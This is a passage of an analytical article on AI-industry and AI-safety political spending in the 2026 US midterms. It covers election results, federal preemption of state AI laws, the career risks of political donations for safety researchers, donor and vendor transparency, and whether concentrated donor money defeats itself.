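In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, whom its campaign presented as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. In Illinois, according to Common Dreams, the network spent more than $1.1 million on former congresswoman Melissa Bean, who also had help from crypto and pro-Israel groups and won a primary for an open seat. The network spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr.'s attempt to return to Congress after nearly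 14 years.

The safety side spread its money less widely. Apart from Bores, only Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican candidate in Texas, had received more than $1 million in support from AI-sceptic groups by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Incumbents like Foushee win the great majority of their races.

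Backing favourites inflates a group's win rate, as it did for Fairshake in 2024. Suppose a group backs 80 candidates who are certain to win and 20 who each have an even chance. It can expect 90 winners even if its spending changes no results. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

Fairshake's record in 2026 shows how large the distortion can be. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting the losing side.

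Even the 10 out of 18 is an imperfect measure of influence. A super PAC may enter a close race because its candidate is struggling, and a loss is then weak evidence about whether its advertisements gained votes. The figure is still more informative than the 92%, because the money could have changed the results of those 18 races.

### The general election

By White's count, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole 2026 cycle. In late October, Sledge found from race ratings and federal filings that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to close general election races.

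Leading the Future could have spent more on the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to WIRED figures that Stan cites. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen blamed anger at data centres and fear of losing jobs to automation. That explanation fits the timing of the retreat, but industry groups also favour safe seats in ordinary years.

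The group spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, and its candidate lost. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Republican Darline Graham. White gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million, which includes the primary runoff. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the day of the election, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Given that opposition, the nickname probably hurt Graham more than it would have two years earlier, but nobody has measured how many votes she lost because of it.

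In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The table shows the competitive races that drew at least $250,000 of AI money and that White listed as decided on the day after the election.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
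| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
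| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |

The results in the table follow party much more closely than views on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took Senate seats in Ohio and Texas, where White lists heavy crypto spending but no AI money. A national swing that large would have beaten many of the Republicans in the table whoever paid for their advertisements. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidate in Alabama also lost.

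White's combined total for crypto and AI is misleading about the AI groups. In the first 12 competitive races decided, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners, but the crypto industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. Without that race, the two industries spent more on winners than on losers, but still lost eight of the other 11 races.

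OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already given up on the approach. In October he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. His judgement is striking because OpenAI's president helped found the largest network. It was also convenient, because by then the super PAC was an embarrassment to OpenAI.

### Scott Wiener's victory

The safety side did get a champion elected in San Francisco. Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in November, beating city supervisor Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Wiener had written California's SB 1047, an early attempt to regulate the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

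Wiener had a large financial advantage. Zhou and Gilman (2026) report in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending to support him and $5 million to support Chan. They also credit his experience and early start. Anthropic employees had given him roughly $200,000 by the end of June, about 1% of the $18 million, so their donations probably did not decide the race.

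The outcome is better for donors who supported both Bores and Wiener than Bores's loss in Manhattan suggests. Much of what Neyman hoped to gain from electing Bores was a member of Congress who understood AI safety and would spend time on it. Wiener can fill that role, and Lasher is likely to vote for AI safety legislation.

### What changed in Congress

If the attacks on Bores had frightened members of Congress, those members would probably avoid AI safety. Neyman's friends in Washington said in the spring that advisers were recommending this. But this is a second-hand account from Neyman, who was asking for donations to Bores at the time.

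Members' public behaviour offers little evidence that fear kept them from backing AI bills. In July, a month after Bores lost, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fear could still have weakened the bills, which would be hard to detect from outside.

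Leading the Future did not get the federal law it wanted to override state rules. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes how the administration spent a year trying to override them without one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws this way.

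Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The timing suggests that lawsuits may influence a legislature sooner than campaign advertisements do, although Colorado's lawmakers could have had other reasons to change the act.

Proposals in Congress moved closer to the states' position over the year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for what their own agencies buy.

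On November 19, after the election, Trahan published a summary that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within a week, for example, a state could demand a report within three days but could not allow a month. This is much closer to Public First's position than to Leading the Future's, because companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

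This change came from the Democrats' victory, which gave Trahan's party control of the House from January 2027. Public First and the other AI groups had little to do with that victory. By late October, industry-side groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to Rouhandeh, so they had favoured the party that lost. Sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans, a small sum in a national election.

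No preemption bill had become law by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast noted that Congress would also have to settle who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A Democratic House cannot enact a federal floor by itself. The bill would need either the signature of a president who has asked for minimal rules or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

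## What can political giving cost donors and the cause of AI safety?

### Jobs in government

Anyone, including a future employer, can look up a person's federal political donations. Some of the people in AI safety who most want to fund candidates might later want to help the government monitor AI, and an administration that prizes loyalty may turn them away for having given to the other party.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, examines how serious the risk to donors' careers is. Its author, a technical person, consulted about seven people in policy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that he knew the author but had not written it himself.

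According to the guide, the risk is greatest for the roughly 4,000 political appointees who lead agencies and advise the president. The White House personnel office looks at their donations, and the author had heard of someone who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift made years earlier to Hillary Clinton. Most of the government's other civilian staff, who number about 2.4 million, are civil servants, whom the law protects from political tests in hiring. The author suspected that the Trump administration sometimes applied such tests anyway, and guessed that giving Democrats more than $10,000 made a civil service job about 20% harder to get. But the author knew of nobody who had lost such a job this way, and a contact in the government thought that donations hardly mattered for engineers.

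The guide includes a questionnaire that scores how well a person would fit into a Republican administration. A security clearance adds four points, and willingness to work for Trump adds three. A past gift to Clinton, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris subtracts two points, and an obvious connection to effective altruism or AI safety subtracts one. The guide advises anyone who scores at least 11 not to give to Democrats and to think seriously about joining the administration. The author admits that adding up points is "kind of silly", since some of the factors multiply, but expects it to work better than half an hour of unaided thought. The threshold is meant to be one that few people reach. The author expects that the government will at some point need only one to five very senior people with a deep knowledge of AI risk, so most technical researchers give up little by donating.

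Neyman considered the same choice by comparing both the gift and the lost job to the value of electing Bores. He estimated that giving $7,000 on launch day raised Bores's chance of winning by 0.07 percentage points, a little less than his other figures imply. He tripled this to about 0.2 points because a person who gives to Bores will probably also give to the few later candidates who are nearly as good. All of these donations together are therefore worth about 0.002 of a Bores victory.

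For the lost job, he put the chance that some administration, now or later, screens applicants by their donations at 50%. If one does, he thought there was a 20% chance that the donation would cost a technical researcher a job they would otherwise get. Let *p* be the chance that the donor will seek a federal job, and *r* the good the donor would do there as a fraction of the good Bores would do if elected. The expected loss is

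0.5 × 0.2 × *p* × *r* = 0.1*pr*.

Giving does more good than harm if 0.1*pr* is less than 0.002, or equivalently if *pr* is below 2%. For governance researchers, Neyman raised the 20% to 40% because he expected more screening for policy jobs, which halves the threshold to 1%.

Suppose a technical researcher has a 10% chance of seeking a federal job and would do 3% as much good there as Bores would in Congress. The product of the two is 0.3%, far below the 2% limit, so this researcher should donate. A governance researcher who would also do 3% as much good, but has a 50% chance of seeking a job, should not donate, because the product is 1.5%, above the 1% limit.

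These limits assume early gifts. By April 2026, Neyman thought a donation to Bores helped his chances only about a quarter as much as one made on launch day. If a donor's other gifts came equally late, the limit for technical researchers would fall to about 0.5%, and the researcher at 0.3% would be much closer to it.

By the same arithmetic, a small gift can be worse than none, because the benefit shrinks with the size of the gift but even a tiny donation leaves a public record. For a $250 gift the limit is 0.07%, so the researcher at 0.3% should keep the money. That researcher breaks even at about $1,050, close to Stein-Perlman's advice to give Democrats either nothing or more than $1,000. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that several people in AI governance said colleagues had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs with gifts of under $10. The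 calculation slightly understates the risk of large gifts, though, because they are harder to explain away.

Some donors face other risks. Neyman estimated a 1% or 2% chance that giving to Democrats would stop a permanent resident from becoming a citizen. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, he also advised people in federal policy to consider not donating to Scott Wiener until Nancy Pelosi announced her retirement, because backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent could hurt them.

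Some people doubt that employers check donation records. In the comments on Neyman's launch-day post, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, one person responded to such doubts by admitting they had looked up other people's donations, though not when hiring. The evidence on either side is almost all anecdotal, and people who lose a job this way may never learn why. But if everyone who understands AI safety avoids donating to protect their chances at a job they never get, the politicians who champion the issue will have little help against the industry's super PACs.

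### Giving mostly to Democrats

Supporters of AI safety mostly recommended Democrats, including Bores and Wiener. In *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*, Ozy Brennan (2026) went further and urged readers to help Democrats take the House and Senate. Brennan's only advice to Republicans who worry about AI was to ask the AI Policy Network for suggestions.

Brennan's case rests mainly on issues other than AI, including President Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election and his defiance of court orders since returning to office. It also cites deep cuts to American foreign aid, which by Brennan's figure had saved 3.3 million lives a year. On AI, Brennan argues that very powerful systems may arrive by the early 2030s, in which case this administration would write many of the rules for them, and Brennan does not trust it to consult experts. If this is right, which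 party holds power matters for AI safety even in races where neither candidate has mentioned the subject.

These wider aims can lead to different choices. Brennan advised donors who don't prioritise AI not to give to Wiener, because San Francisco would elect a Democrat anyway. That made Wiener attractive to donors who do prioritise AI, since persuading Democrats to choose one Democrat over another is cheaper than persuading Republicans to vote for one.

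*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that advocates should keep AI safety separate from other causes. In its example, an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth campaigns about it on television while posting constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt her about the asteroid. According to the essay, AI safety has to engage in politics because it needs laws and treaties, but every opinion its advocates voice on an unrelated matter pushes away someone who might have agreed with them about AI.

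The essay's main evidence is climate change, which campaigners presented as a danger to everyone's children. Fossil fuel companies still turned it into a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by taking up many other left-wing causes. To avoid this, the essay recommends that safety organisations stay nonpartisan, that prominent advocates keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties. A commenter objected that the comparison is too simple, since about half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. Another thought that the left was already the safety movement's natural ally, and that advocates who kept their distance from it had ended up working for the AI companies instead.

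The essay allows endorsements based on AI safety, so a donor who gave only to Bores and Wiener would be following its advice. That donor would still look like a Democrat in the public record. Brennan's longer list is harder to reconcile with the essay, and the choice between that list and the essay's advice depends on how much Republican support AI legislation will need. It needs some for now, because the president is a Republican and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

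Public First funds both parties. This gives it some influence even where it spends nothing, because a politician in either party has to consider that it might back an opponent. But funding both parties can also offend people on both sides. A reader who commented on Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* accused Public First Action of backing "MAGA conservatives" with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and of alienating the left by spending in contentious primaries. Giving to both parties helps an individual even less, at least with the people who hire for the White House. According to the LessWrong guide, it does not make a donor look neutral, and someone who has given to the wrong party may need to give about five times as much to the right one to make up for it.

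### Carrick Flynn and the money from FTX

A political campaign had already damaged the effective altruism movement's reputation. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher from the movement, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Individual effective altruists gave his campaign an estimated $900,000. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then spent $11 million to support him. Flynn won about 19% of the vote and lost to Andrea Salinas, who won about 38%.

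The super PAC's money may even have lost him votes by making him look like an outsider whom a crypto billionaire was forcing on the district. The super PAC's other choices also raised questions about its motives. It supported Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, who sat on the subcommittee that oversees the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the agency to which Bankman-Fried wanted to move crypto regulation. This does not prove that crypto motivated the support, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the campaign became part of the scandal.

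Critics within the movement blamed the way donors had decided to give. Many had followed prominent members' enthusiasm without asking how likely their money was to change the result. The main public estimate was very rough, and users of the movement's forum voted down some comments that raised doubts. One early donor later said they might have decided differently had they known a super PAC would spend millions, since each further gift then helps a campaign less. Other donors answered that a long shot can be worth funding even if it fails, and that one defeat is weak evidence about campaign donations in general.

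Neyman avoided some of these mistakes in the appeal for Bores by giving estimates and asking readers for objections. Bores was also a sitting legislator who had sponsored an AI law, whereas Flynn had never held office.

Opponents could accuse Anthropic and effective altruists of buying Bores a seat, and cite the donations from Anthropic employees. Transformer reported that a government accountability group said ties between the campaign and DREAM NYC, a super PAC that one of those employees helped fund, raised concerns about illegal coordination. The claim that donors bought Bores's views is weak, because he had already got the RAISE Act through the legislature when most of this money arrived. It is fairer to say that they paid to help someone who agreed with them, and Leading the Future would describe its own spending the same way.

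Voters may not distinguish between AI donors who want tougher rules and those who don't. The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI in "Big AI", a small set of companies and investors that it says is spending to buy political influence. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, reported by Bot Mutiny, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them. Guardrails Alliance, which wants tougher rules, paid for the poll, and people often overstate how much such things affect their vote. But Guardrails Alliance is itself an AI super PAC, so the candidates it supports would have the same problem.

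### Hidden donors and hidden vendors

Public First made itself easier to attack by keeping most of its donors secret. In April 2026 Transformer calculated that Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Only six individuals had given to the super PACs openly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PACs, which was embarrassing for Public First Action because it lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

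Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and many other political groups use it. Transformer also conceded that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes, since AI companies are asked to reveal dangers to the public, while campaign groups are asked to reveal who might be corrupting politicians. Some secret donors may just be protecting their careers, which a commenter on the LessWrong guide suggested as a use for such groups. Whatever the donor's reason, voters still don't know who is trying to persuade them.

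Leading the Future was not fully open either. Its own 501(c)(4) does not name its donors. Greg Brockman and his wife gave as private individuals, which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the elections. Perplexity is barred from funding federal campaigns because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a legally separate company.

In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC about Leading the Future's spending. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, had made 96.8% of its payments to Lantern Production Consultants, and its Republican arm, American Mission, had made more than 94% of its payments to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, used mail centres in Nevada as addresses and had no websites. The complaint alleges that they are shells that hide the firms that make the advertisements and advise the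 super PACs. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that a committee may not use a shell company for this purpose and must report the firms that do the work.

By late October the two companies had received more than $38 million, according to figures in Bot Mutiny. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal, and nobody has ruled otherwise. A ruling may be a long way off, because the FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reported in May that the agency had had fewer than four for more than a year.

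The criticism of Public First still applies despite the complaint. Voters need donors' names to know whose interests an advertisement serves, and Leading the Future's super PACs disclosed theirs. Vendors' names matter more to regulators, who can use them to check whether a super PAC shares consultants with a candidate it is supposed to be independent of.

### Does concentrated money defeat itself?

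Much more money for AI safety may be coming, because employees of the leading AI companies stand to become very rich when those companies go public. In his summer 2026 essay *The Flood*, Anton Leicht warns that this money could do harm if it all passes through the few existing advocacy groups and super PACs. When a movement consists of a handful of organisations with similar donors, opponents know whom to attack and can raise money by doing so. They may not need to match the movement's spending, because a much smaller sum can draw enough hostile attention to undermine its efforts.

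Leicht's example is the Manhattan race, where each network's choice of a side gave the other network a reason to oppose that side. Leicht says such fights led congressional leaders to advise members to take no position on AI. The race is better evidence for the point about escalation than for the point about cheap opposition, because Bores also faced Michael Bloomberg's money and Lasher's endorsements.

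A second problem is that a few organisations tend to pursue a single strategy. Leicht's main evidence is the response to the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. The nearly 300-page draft proposed a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, with stronger enforcement and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably have wanted to negotiate over this trade.

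Prominent safety groups rejected the draft outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht, who liked the draft, sees two reasons for this response. The groups believed that public concern about AI was growing and that a later deal would be better. They had also allied with child safety campaigners, labour unions and populists to stop an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and most of those allies would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced AI. Leicht accepts that both choices were reasonable and that the draft would probably have failed anyway. The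 lasting harm is that a politician with an unusual idea for making AI safer may now expect the safety movement to run attack advertisements against them.

Trahan's behaviour so far doesn't support that fear. She kept working on AI bills, and by November she had moved towards the groups' position on state laws. The groups did get a better offer by waiting, though probably more because of the election than the advertisements. Less prominent members may still have drawn the lesson that Leicht describes, but there would be no record of the bills they were afraid to write.

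Leicht's remedy is "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". Donors in San Francisco disagree about almost everything except the importance of AI. Some want to nationalise the AI companies, while others would trust them to develop the technology responsibly. Separate funds could represent these different views and approach politicians who would refuse money from the existing groups. For instance, a candidate on the populist left might reject anyone with ties to an AI company, while a pro-technology moderate might accept narrow safety rules from a group that opposes most other regulation. Such funds need experienced staff and a reputation in Washington, which take time to build, so Leicht wants donors to announce their interests before they have the money. The drawback is that the funds will sometimes campaign against each other.

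Defenders of a single organisation reply that concentrating resources works in politics, as Fairshake's success suggests. They also expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology, and doubt that any Democrat can succeed against unions, child safety groups, the industry and public opinion at once. On this view, safety donors should accept the alliance and its terms. Leicht answers that money matters most in getting a politician to take up the issue. Once a group has enough to do that, further millions mostly go into hard-fought elections, where even a very large sum failed to elect Bores.

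Splitting the money also does less to hide a movement than Leicht suggests if the same people supply it. A commenter on the *Considerations around career costs of political donations* guide noted that only one major news outlet would have to notice the same few hundred names on the donor lists of candidates with particular views on AI. Unless new funds attracted new donors, their filings would lead reporters back to the same group.
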